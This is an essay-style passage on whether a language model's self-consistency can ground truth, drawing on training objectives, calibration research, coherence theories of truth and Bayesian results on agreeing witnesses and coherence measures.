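# Can a Language Model's Internal Consistency Ground Its Notions of Truth and Consistency?

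## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Developers first adjust its billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In the first stage, they do not label sentences as true or false. Yet the finished model often answers factual questions correctly, and on request it classifies statements as true or false and pairs of statements as compatible or contradictory.

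To judge whether such answers deserve trust, people often ask a model the same question many times, or reword it, and take a stable answer as a good sign. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), for instance, treats the consistency of a model's answers across different contexts as a measure of credibility. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the agreement comes from. If a model's notions of truth and consistency both derive from the statistics of text, agreement among its answers may show only what the text made probable. The question is therefore whether internal consistency can ground those notions, that is, connect them to how things are.

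### Predicting the next token

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then computes the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and it is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.61 for 0.01. Pretraining changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

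Suppose the corpus contains the words "The capital of Australia is" 100 times, with "Canberra" next in 70 cases and "Sydney" in the other 30. Treat each city as one token, and suppose that nothing earlier in the passages helps to tell the cases apart. A model that gives probability q to "Canberra" and 1 − q to "Sydney" then has an average loss of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of about 0.61 nats. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of almost zero on each of the 70 true sentences but 4.61 nats on each of the 30 false ones, for an average of about 1.39 nats. Even a model that split its probability evenly between the two cities would do better, with a loss of 0.69 nats.

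The result holds for any context and any number of candidate words. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) explains that the expected loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the corpus, so the loss is lowest when the two match. Real models only approach this minimum. They also have more context than the example allows, so they can lower their loss by learning which kinds of text contain which claims. If most of the "Sydney" sentences came from lists of popular mistakes, for example, a model could predict "Sydney" in those lists and "Canberra" elsewhere.

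False sentences in a corpus are only one reason why the probabilities of text do not always match the facts. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Models also make errors on rare facts. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the uneven frequency of facts in the corpus as a primary source of false output, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a model to text leads to errors even when the text contains none. Its analysis predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

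### Post-training

A model fresh from pretraining continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To adapt it, developers use post-training, which usually begins with example answers on which they minimise the same log-loss as before. Then they let the model produce its own answers and raise the probability of those that score well. The scores come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as comparing the result of a sum with the known result. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that training against automatic checks has become the dominant method for models that reason at length. Wagner and Abend point out that each score belongs to a single answer, so a model maximises its average score by putting all its probability on the best-scoring answer.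 Developers add a penalty that keeps the model near the pretrained one. If the scorer knows Australian geography, the 0.7 on "Canberra" moves towards 1, and the model gains information that the corpus alone did not supply. Scoring can also do harm, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues argue rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

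### Four quantities that pass for confidence

"How sure is the model that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" has at least four answers, because researchers measure four different things.

One is the probability of the string, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A low value does not indicate that the string is false, because the probability depends on length and phrasing. It shrinks as the string gets longer, whatever the string asserts. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a sequence of fifty words, each with probability 0.8, which has a probability of about 0.000014. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, observe that a model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability of a single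 answer is then divided among these strings. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) models string probability as the joint effect of the message a writer intends and the writer's wording.

Alternatively, a researcher can show the model a finished statement, ask "True or false?", and measure the probability of the token "True". This removes much of the competition for probability between different phrasings of the same claim. The result is still a next-token probability, but the next token is now a verdict on the statement.

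The share of sampled answers that agree can be used to estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities. Keeling and Street give the example of a model asked in 100 separate trials who directed *Fight Club*. If it names David Fincher 95 times, the method assigns about 95% confidence to that answer. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the method assigns about 40% confidence to Fincher. Someone has to group the answers by meaning before counting them.

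Finally, the model can state a probability in words, for example by printing "75%". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls such a figure "a separate observable channel". This is right, because the printed figure is itself a string of tokens, and nothing forces it to equal the probability with which the model produces the answer it describes. Wagner and Abend nonetheless consider this the only theoretically sound way to get probabilities of events from a model without training a separate estimator. In their example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that must predict the next toss should always answer "heads", so its probability for "heads" should be near 1. The model should answer 60% only when it is asked for the probability itself.

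None of the four necessarily measures a degree of belief. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and warn that current techniques might measure them inaccurately even if they exist.

### Consistency, coherence, agreement and calibration

A set of sentences is logically consistent if all of them can be true together. "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat" are inconsistent. The essay *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* uses this pair to argue that a statistical model of a contradictory corpus keeps the contradiction, producing one claim or the other depending on the prompt. Sentences can be consistent even if all of them are false, as with "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". One sentence entails another if there is no possible situation in which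 the first is true and the second false. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" entails "Australia has a capital".

Probabilistic coherence extends the idea to degrees of belief, which must obey the laws of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05. Someone who bets at those credences would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, spending $105 to get back $100 either way. A language model's next-token probabilities always sum to 1 because its last computation rescales them, but this guarantees coherence only over tokens. When asked separately about a statement and its negation, the same model can give "True" a probability of 0.75 for the first and 0.30 for the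 second. Coherent credences can also be inaccurate. A credence of 0.01 that Canberra is Australia's capital and 0.99 that it is not satisfies every law of probability.

Self-agreement means that a model gives the same answer across repeated samples, rewordings or related questions. Two small trials by Kalai and colleagues show why it is more useful for detecting errors in some cases than in others. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and three attempts produced three different wrong dates. Comparing those answers would have led anyone to suspect a guess. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. Agreement separates right answers from wrong ones when the right answers cluster and the wrong ones scatter, a condition that *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*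 places on its use. Wrong answers based on popular misconceptions also cluster, so agreement doesn't separate them from right ones.

Calibration, unlike the properties above, compares a model with the facts. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the pretrained-only models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were overconfident, and reasoning step by step worsened calibration on mathematics problems. They attribute the good calibration to pretraining with log-loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, shifting some probability away from its most likely answers would lower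 its loss, so pretraining tends to remove the gap wherever the model can easily learn the correction.

The four quantities differ in how well they pass this test. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probability of the answer's letter was the best calibrated signal, followed by the share of ten samples that gave the answer, verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. The percentages clustered at multiples of five, and some were below 25% on questions with only four options. On open-ended questions, where token probabilities also reflect phrasing, hedges did better than the average token probability, though both had large errors. Wagner and Abend would deny that the signals should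 match one another, because a model trained to give the best answer should produce it with a probability higher than its chance of being right. That objection does not affect the ranking, because Terranova and colleagues scored each signal against correct answers.

A sentence's truth conditions are the way the world would have to be for the sentence to be true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true in exactly the possible situations where Australia's capital is Canberra, however often anyone writes the sentence. A source of answers is truth-tracking if its answers vary reliably with the facts, so that if the facts had been different, its answers would have been too.

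### The sceptical argument

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, state the sceptic's starting point with an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Asked who first walked on the Moon, a model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the commonest continuation in its training text; a model trained only on astrology, they add, would produce astrologically plausible answers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the result as plausibility standing in for evaluation, in systems without internal machinery for verification. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) extends the complaint to consistency, and rejects any equation of truth with accuracy against the training data and consistency of output. In premises, the argument runs:

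1. The probabilities a model has learned fix what it treats as true.
2. The same probabilities fix what it treats as consistent.
3. A check that uses the model's standard of consistency to support its standard of truth therefore never leaves the probabilities.
4. A check that never leaves the probabilities cannot show that an answer is true as well as probable.

Conclusion: a model's internal consistency cannot ground its notion of truth.

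If we swap the counts in the Canberra corpus, so that 70 sentences name Sydney, the lowest possible loss is still 0.61 nats, the samples agree with one another as often as before, and the probabilities still sum to 1. Every measure of agreement on this question stays the same, but the favoured answer is now false.

Nobody disputes that training on text caused the model to sort statements as it does. But the sceptic needs "fix" in premise 1 to mean something stronger, that the sorting reflects only how common the claims were. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "pretraining minimises prediction error" to "all the model does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy". In their view it overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) adds that truth and belief are among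 the things that make a continuation likely, although a single score mixes them with mood, tone, memory and much else. A model could track some truths at second hand through its probabilities. If Australia had chosen Perth as its capital, most writers would have written "Perth", and a model trained on their text would have learned it. How far this goes is an empirical and mathematical question. The evidence on premise 1 comes from theorems about text, small models trained on known mixtures of true and false statements, studies of internal states, and training that brings in outside checks.

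Premise 2 can be tested by checking whether a model's answers to logically related questions fit together. The step to premise 4 raises a subtler difficulty. Suppose a model has learned that a country has one capital and that national parliaments usually sit there. It can then check a claim about Australia's capital against other sentences, including those that place Parliament House in Canberra. The check still uses only text, as premise 3 says, but the writers of those other sentences may have made different mistakes. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether agreement among partly independent sources can support a claim when no single source has been checked, which is an old problem about coherence and truth. Results from training models on self-agreement are also relevant to this problem.

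Three questions tend to get confused here. The first, raised by the sceptical argument, is about sufficiency, or whether agreement of any kind makes truth likely enough to rely on. The second is whether truth consists in a kind of agreement, as the coherence theory of truth holds, which would change the terms of the first question. The third is whether the agreement is logical consistency at all. A model that answers "yes" to everything gives the same answers across samples, but it affirms both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that Sydney is. The same doubt applies to working methods. *Is This Your Final Answer?* defines entailment in terms of possible worlds, as logicians do, but estimates it from how consistently a model answers across contexts, which is a fact about the model's behaviour.

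Meaning is a separate issue. A weathervane tracks the direction of the wind and would point elsewhere if the wind changed, but it takes further argument to show that it makes a statement with truth conditions. Similarly, even if a model's answers varied reliably with the facts, it would take further argument to show that its sentences have truth conditions, and rival theories of meaning differ on whether they do.

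## Philosophical and formal arguments about consistency and truth

Philosophers have made three different claims for coherence. The first is that a belief's truth consists in nothing more than its fit with other beliefs. The second is that a person can be justified in holding a belief because it fits with the rest of what they believe. The third is that coherence is evidence of truth, so learning that several beliefs or reports fit together makes them more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that modern philosophers who think coherence justifies belief typically do not think truth consists in it. Many of them still treat coherence as a sign of truth.

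A detective who trusts three statements because they match treats coherence as evidence of truth, without assuming that it makes the statements true. The sceptical argument about language models also concerns evidence. According to its fourth premise, a check confined to a model's probabilities cannot show that an answer is true. If truth were itself a kind of coherence, that premise might be false, because a thorough enough check of agreement could then be a check of truth.

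The American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued that anyone who accepts coherence as the test of truth must also accept it as the nature of truth. If truth were correspondence with the facts, he reasoned, nothing would guarantee that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matched them, so coherence would not be a test of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* reports Nicholas Rescher's reply that the argument works only if the test is infallible. A good test can sometimes give the wrong result, so it need not be the same thing as what it tests for. Fever, for example, is a useful sign of infection but is not the infection itself.

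### Truth as coherence

According to the coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with a particular set of propositions, known as the specified set. According to its main rival, the correspondence theory, truth depends on objective features of the world. Coherentists disagree about what coherence is and which propositions make up the specified set.

Some early versions of the coherence theory of truth equated coherence with consistency, which cannot be right. "Jane Austen owned exactly 40 books" and "Jane Austen owned exactly 41 books" may each be consistent with everything in the specified set of propositions, but they cannot both be true. Later versions therefore require that members of the set entail the proposition, or, as the British idealist F. H. Bradley held, that propositions explain and support one another. Coherentists generally agree that the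 set consists of propositions that someone believes. James Young chooses the largest consistent set that actual people now believe. Hilary Putnam's version uses what people with our limited abilities would believe at some limit of inquiry, and some idealists seem to have had in mind the beliefs of an omniscient being.

Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth in 1907 on the grounds that rival systems can be equally coherent. For example, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of propositions, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. A coherentist cannot reject the hanging because it conflicts with the facts, since that would concede the correspondence theory. Choosing the largest or simplest system does not solve the problem either, because two rivals can tie.

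Coherentists answer that truth is coherence with a system people believe, not with just any set, and that nobody believes the system in which Austen is hanged. Ralph Walker then asked what makes it true that people believe one system and not the other. If it is true because people believe that they believe it, a regress begins, and the system in which Austen is hanged can include its own claims about what people believe. If it is true simply because they do believe it, at least one truth seems to rest on a fact. Defenders reply that they can admit this fact and still hold that the sentence reporting it is true because it coheres with other beliefs. This reply avoids contradiction, but the theory still relies on a fact about people to pick out the right system.

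If truth is coherence with what people believe, now or at the limit of inquiry, then a model's answers are not true merely because they agree with one another. The model's training text includes fiction and jokes as well as sincere assertions, so it contains fragments of many systems that nobody believes. A coherentist could count the model itself as a believer, but would then have to argue that it has beliefs and explain why its system should outrank that of an equally coherent rival model.

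Another objection is that some truths may not cohere with any set of beliefs. Either Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she wrote some other number, so some statement of the exact number is true. Yet no such statement coheres with anything people believe, and probably none ever will. The version with an omniscient believer escapes the objection, because such a being would know the number. Other coherentists reply that the objection assumes a proposition can be true without cohering with any set of beliefs, which they deny. But this reply requires them to give up the principle that every proposition is either true or false. Few people would accept that there is no fact about how many sentences Austen wrote merely because nobody counted.

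Russell also argued that coherence presupposes logic. Calling two propositions incoherent relies on the law of non-contradiction, so coherence cannot make that law true. Coherentists answer that the law does cohere with our beliefs, including the belief that reasoning and communication would be impossible without it. Whether or not that answer succeeds, it shows that a coherence theory needs a working logic. Before we could apply a coherence theory to a model that affirms a statement in one conversation and its negation in another, we would have to establish that the model's standard for which statements fit together is logical.

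### A consistent system that contains a falsehood

Consistency falls short of truth even in arithmetic, where it might seem to be enough because nobody can check claims about numbers by observing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions mathematics as a field where a coherence theory of truth may appeal even to people who reject it elsewhere.

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" becomes the statement, called Con, that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove Con.

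If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic plus the negation of Con, which states that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If the enlarged system led to a contradiction, Con would be provable in Peano arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem rules this out. Yet if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the added statement is false, because it asserts that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and no such proof exists.

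A search for contradictions would never expose the error. For each particular number, the enlarged system can prove that this number is not the code of such a proof, yet it also proves that some number is. These theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, but no finite deduction from them reaches a contradiction. A coherentist can still say that mathematicians believe Con and not its negation, or that coherence requires more than consistency. Either reply may save the coherence theory, but only by adding something to consistency.

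### Coherence as a reason to believe

The coherence theory of justification is easiest to understand as an answer to a regress. If Lucy believes she will pass an exam because she believes she has prepared well, she needs a reason for the second belief too. If every reason needs another, the chain never ends. Laurence BonJour proposed in 1985 that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of beliefs, and to single beliefs only as parts of them. In his account, a coherent system must be logically consistent. It becomes more coherent as the inferential links among its beliefs grow in number and strength, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or leaves anomalies unexplained.

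Critics asked how a purely internal property of a system could be any guide to the world outside it. They also repeated Russell's point about rival systems. If coherence were enough for justification, believers in two incompatible but equally coherent systems would both have justified beliefs. Most coherentists responded by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour relied on beliefs that arise spontaneously, without inference, and Paul Thagard's principle of "data priority" gives observation statements some acceptability of their own. This concedes a good deal, because coherence then only strengthens beliefs that already have some support from elsewhere. We can still ask how much it strengthens them and under what conditions.

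### Agreeing witnesses

In the classic example, given by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis in 1946, several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone adds little to the story's credibility, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. Yet the witnesses' agreement can make it highly probable because, in Lewis's words, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". A false witness could tell any of many stories, so two false witnesses would seldom happen to tell the same one.

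Suppose a question has ten possible answers, each equally likely at the outset to be correct. Two independent sources are each right 40% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Both give the same wrong answer with probability 9 × (0.6/9)² = 0.04. They therefore agree 20% of the time, and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.16/0.20, or 80%. If a third independent source of the same quality gives the same answer, the probability that it is right rises to 96%.

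If the second source merely copies the first, the two always agree and the shared answer is right 40% of the time, exactly as often as one source alone. Other changes to the example also matter:

| Two sources that agree | Chance that their answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, errors spread evenly | 80% |
| One copies the other half the time | 47% |
| One always copies the other | 40% |
| Independent, but all errors fall on one popular mistake | 31% |
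| Independent, errors spread evenly, but each right only 10% of the time | 10% |

The popular mistake is the most troubling case. Neither source copies the other, and each is as accurate as before. But they agree on the mistake with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and on the truth with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so an answer they agree on is less credible than one source's answer alone. Lewis's argument depends on sources having many different ways to go wrong.

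Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, states the conditions precisely. Let E1 and E2 be two reports that A is true. They are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether A is true, learning that one witness made the report does not change the probability that the other did:

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).

Independent reports can still make each other more likely as long as we do not know whether A is true. Two witnesses who both observed a robbery will tend to say the same thing, because the robbery influenced both. Independence rules out any link between their reports other than the robbery itself. The reports must also be partially reliable, meaning that each raises the probability of A without making it certain. Olsson notes that full independence is not essential. A little influence between the witnesses weakens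 the effect of their agreement without removing it, as in the case of the source that copies half the time.

BonJour thought that Lewis required too much, and that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility even if no report had any on its own. The last row of the table is a counterexample. A source that is right 10% of the time on a question with ten answers is only guessing, and when two such sources agree, they are still right 10% of the time. In general, if a report alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, then a witness is just as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true. With independent witnesses, the probability of both reports in each case is the product of their separate probabilities, so the two reports together are also equally likely whether A is true or false, and they leave the probability of A unchanged. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997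 for witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended it to reports with different contents.

Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, disputes the lesson that philosophers have drawn from the proof. He argues that the proof shows only that each report must be relevant for their agreement to count, not that anyone must give weight to the single reports before noticing the agreement. He recalls seeing an odd shadow in his small son's room one night and thinking nothing of it. Later his son said something like "snake" while playing, and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". The children often pretended to see animals, so neither remark alone would have worried him, but the three events together made him search the room, where he found a snake.

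Poston is right about the order in which a person's confidence can change, but his story does not show that reports with no connection to the facts can support one another. The shadow and the remarks were useful because a snake caused them. Similarly, agreement among a language model's answers could reveal a connection with the facts that we had not suspected, but it could not substitute for such a connection.

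### Repeated samples from one model

Suppose someone asks a language model the same question 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model has the same weights and receives the same prompt each time, so the answers are independent draws from one probability distribution. They are independent given that distribution, but Lewis's argument needs reports that are independent given the facts, so the answers don't count as 50 independent witnesses.

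Suppose we know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but know nothing about the model. If its first answer is "Sydney", we learn that it probably gives "Sydney" a substantial probability, so we should expect to see that answer again. Knowing the right answer therefore does not make the samples independent, although it would make the reports of Lewis's witnesses independent. In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on 40% of questions. Its 50 samples always agree, and their shared answer is right 40% of the time, just as when one source copies another.

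When witnesses are independent and their errors scatter, each further agreement makes the answer more likely to be correct, as in the step from 80% to 96%. But further samples from a model only give a more precise estimate of its distribution. In the Canberra example, the share of samples with the answer "Canberra" settles near 70%, its share in the corpus.

Agreement among samples can still be good evidence when it tracks accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that most of the pretrained-only models they tested were well calibrated, so the share of samples behind an answer roughly matched how often such answers were right. Suppose a model is right on 85% of the questions on which all 50 of its samples agree. A unanimous answer to a similar question then deserves about 85% confidence, and a thousand more samples would barely change that. Finding the 85% figure requires comparing the model's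 answers with correct ones, and this comparison connects the agreement with the facts.

The people who wrote a model's training text may be partly independent witnesses. If they are, the model's favoured answer already reflects their agreement, and sampling the model again adds no new testimony. Asking a different model is closer to finding another witness, but models trained on overlapping text may have learned the same mistakes. How often they share errors has to be measured.

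### Does more coherence mean more probable truth?

Even when sources are independent and partially reliable, the more coherent of two sets of reports is not necessarily the more likely to be true. Settling whether it is requires a measure of coherence, and joint probability is a poor one. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a robbery. In one case, two witnesses both say that Steve did it. In another, one witness says that it was Steve, Martin or David, and the other says that it was Steve, John or James. In both cases, the probability that both statements are true is 0.1, the probability that Steve did it, but the witnesses who both name only Steve agree much more closely.

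One alternative is relative overlap, the probability that both statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. It equals 1 for the witnesses who both name Steve and 0.2 for the others. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It equals 10 for the witnesses who name Steve and about 1.1 for the others. The two measures differ in how they rate two witnesses who both say "Steve, Martin or David". Their overlap is 1, the same as for two who name Steve, but their score on Shogenji's measure is only 3.3, because agreement on something vague is less striking.

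Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that more coherent sets of claims are often less likely to be true. Suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims seem to conflict until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. Rick's claim makes the set more coherent, but all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson found a flaw in this argument. We also know that Jane, Carl and Rick made these claims, and Rick's report can make the other two more believable. The relevant probability is therefore that of the claims given the reports. Bovens and Olsson showed that this probability can be higher for a larger, more coherent set than for a smaller one. Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if a higher value always goes with a higher probability of the claims given the reports.

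Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that four attractive assumptions cannot all hold:

- Separability: the more coherent the information, the more confident we should be that it is true, other things being equal.
- Probabilism: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the propositions.
- Holism: coherence applies to sets of any size.
- Ordering: of any two sets, one is more coherent than the other, or they are equally coherent.

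Their sources are independent and equally reliable. Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if the content is false, divided by the probability that it makes it if the content is true. Reliability is 1 − x, so it is 0 for a useless source and 1 for a perfect one. For three reports, let a0, a1, a2 and a3 be the probabilities, before anyone reports, that exactly none, one, two or three of the propositions are false. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that all three are true, given the reports:

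a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + a3x³).

They compare two sets of three propositions, here labelled S and T, that are equally likely beforehand to be entirely true:

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, reliability 0.9 | All true, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When the sources are very reliable, two false reports together are so unlikely that the main risk is a single false one, and that risk is lower for T. When the sources are less reliable, two false reports become a serious possibility, and T does worse because its prior probability for that case is 0.70. Coherence does not depend on how reliable the sources are, so Separability fails at a reliability of 0.9 if S is the more coherent set and at 0.5 if T is.

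Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the simplest case there is, two witnesses who make the same claim. In this model a witness is either perfectly reliable or a guesser, and we do not know which. A guesser makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's own prior probability, whether or not it is true. If the claim has prior probability h and each witness is reliable with probability r, its probability after both reports is

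(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

Suppose a specific claim has a prior of 0.1 and a vaguer one has a prior of 0.3. If r is 0.1, two agreeing reports make the specific claim 33% probable and the vaguer one 45% probable. If r is 0.8, the specific claim becomes the more probable one, at 99.5% against 98.9%. Guessers rarely agree on an unlikely claim, so when reliable witnesses are common, agreement on such a claim is a strong sign that the witnesses are reliable. When reliable witnesses are rare, the claim with the higher prior remains more probable. Any measure that ranks one agreement as more coherent than the other will therefore be wrong for some value of r. Olsson proves more generally that in such cases no measure can be truth-conducive unless it gives every agreement the same value.

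Relative overlap gives every full agreement the same value, so it escapes the theorem. Olsson had already found a different problem with it. Suppose two people in a small group both report that a die landed on one, while in a large group 99 people report a one and another person reports a one or a two. The overlap is perfect in the small group and only 0.5 in the large group, but we would be more confident of a one after hearing from the large group.

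The two theorems differ in what they hold fixed. Bovens and Hartmann fix both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the information is true. Olsson fixes only the probability that a witness is reliable, because he considers prior probability too closely connected to coherence to be a separate factor. He also points out that Bovens and Hartmann's proof does not rule out a measure that counts S and T as equally coherent.

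Critics have attacked the assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann themselves consider Ordering the weakest assumption, because it may make no sense to ask which of two very different sets is more coherent. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that their choice of what to hold fixed is not clearly appropriate and that other plausible choices avoid the result. His challenge is fair, but if we hold enough other things fixed, coherence becomes truth-conducive by definition. Huemer has instead questioned the definition of independence, though the standard definition has proved useful in many other fields.

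Other philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations showed that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is the more probable one in most cases. Coherence could then serve as a rule of thumb. Incoherence also remains a good reason to reconsider, since inconsistent statements cannot all be true. The theorems give reason not to treat a language model's consistency score as the probability that its answers are true. Without separate information about the model's reliability, a higher score does not even guarantee a more probable set of answers.

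### Accuracy and coherent degrees of belief

Probabilistic coherence, the requirement that degrees of belief (credences) obey the laws of probability, always brings a person closer to the truth in one precise sense. The argument for this requires a measure of inaccuracy, and the most popular is the Brier score. It adds up the squared distances between a person's credences and the ideal ones, which are 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better.

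Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if A is true, and also 0.52 if A is false. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The coherent credences are therefore more accurate whether A is true or false, so they are said to dominate the incoherent ones.

The same thing happens with any incoherent pair. We can plot the credences in A and not-A as a point on a square. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal where the two credences add to 1. The ideal credences are at its two ends, one for A being true and the other for A being false. If a point lies off the diagonal, moving it to the nearest point on the diagonal brings it closer to both ends. The credences of 0.75 and 0.30 from the earlier betting example move to 0.725 and 0.275, and their score improves by 0.00125 whether A is true or false.

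The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives the general theorem, which covers any finite set of propositions and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any alternative. Under such a rule, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The log-loss used in pretraining is also strictly proper, which is why the best probability for "Canberra" in the earlier example was exactly its share of the corpus.

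Philosophers disagree about whether dominance makes incoherence irrational. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. The person has a credence of 0.7 in heads, which fits the evidence, and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates this one has a different credence in heads, so the guaranteed gain in accuracy would require giving up the credence that the evidence supports. Another objection concerns cases in which credences affect the facts. If a mind-reader arranges the world so that one particular incoherent set of credences is accurate and all others are inaccurate, switching from it to a set that dominates it would make the person's beliefs less accurate. Some defenders respond by limiting the argument to cases in which credences do not affect the facts.

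Even if the argument succeeds, it guarantees only that for each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate. Many other coherent sets may be far less accurate. If A is true, the incoherent credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A score 0.52. The coherent credences from the earlier Canberra example, 0.01 in A and 0.99 in not-A, score 0.99² + 0.99², or about 1.96, which is close to the worst possible score of 2.

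Accuracy does not always require logical consistency either. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who believes of every ticket that it will lose has an inconsistent set of beliefs, because one ticket must win. But 99 of the 100 beliefs are true. If a true belief scores R and a false one scores −W, each belief has an expected score of 0.99R − 0.01W, which is positive when W is less than 99R. Dropping any one belief would make the set consistent, but the dropped belief would have a 99% chance of being true.

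## Mathematical results on what text probabilities reveal

A perfect predictor of text is a hypothetical model that gives every string the probability with which writers produce it. Training to minimise log-loss pushes real models towards this ideal, although no finite corpus is enough to reach it. The ideal helps separate two objections that the sceptical argument treats as one. Some facts may leave no trace in the probabilities of text, so no amount of text could supply them. Others may leave a trace that a model trained on a finite sample fails to learn.

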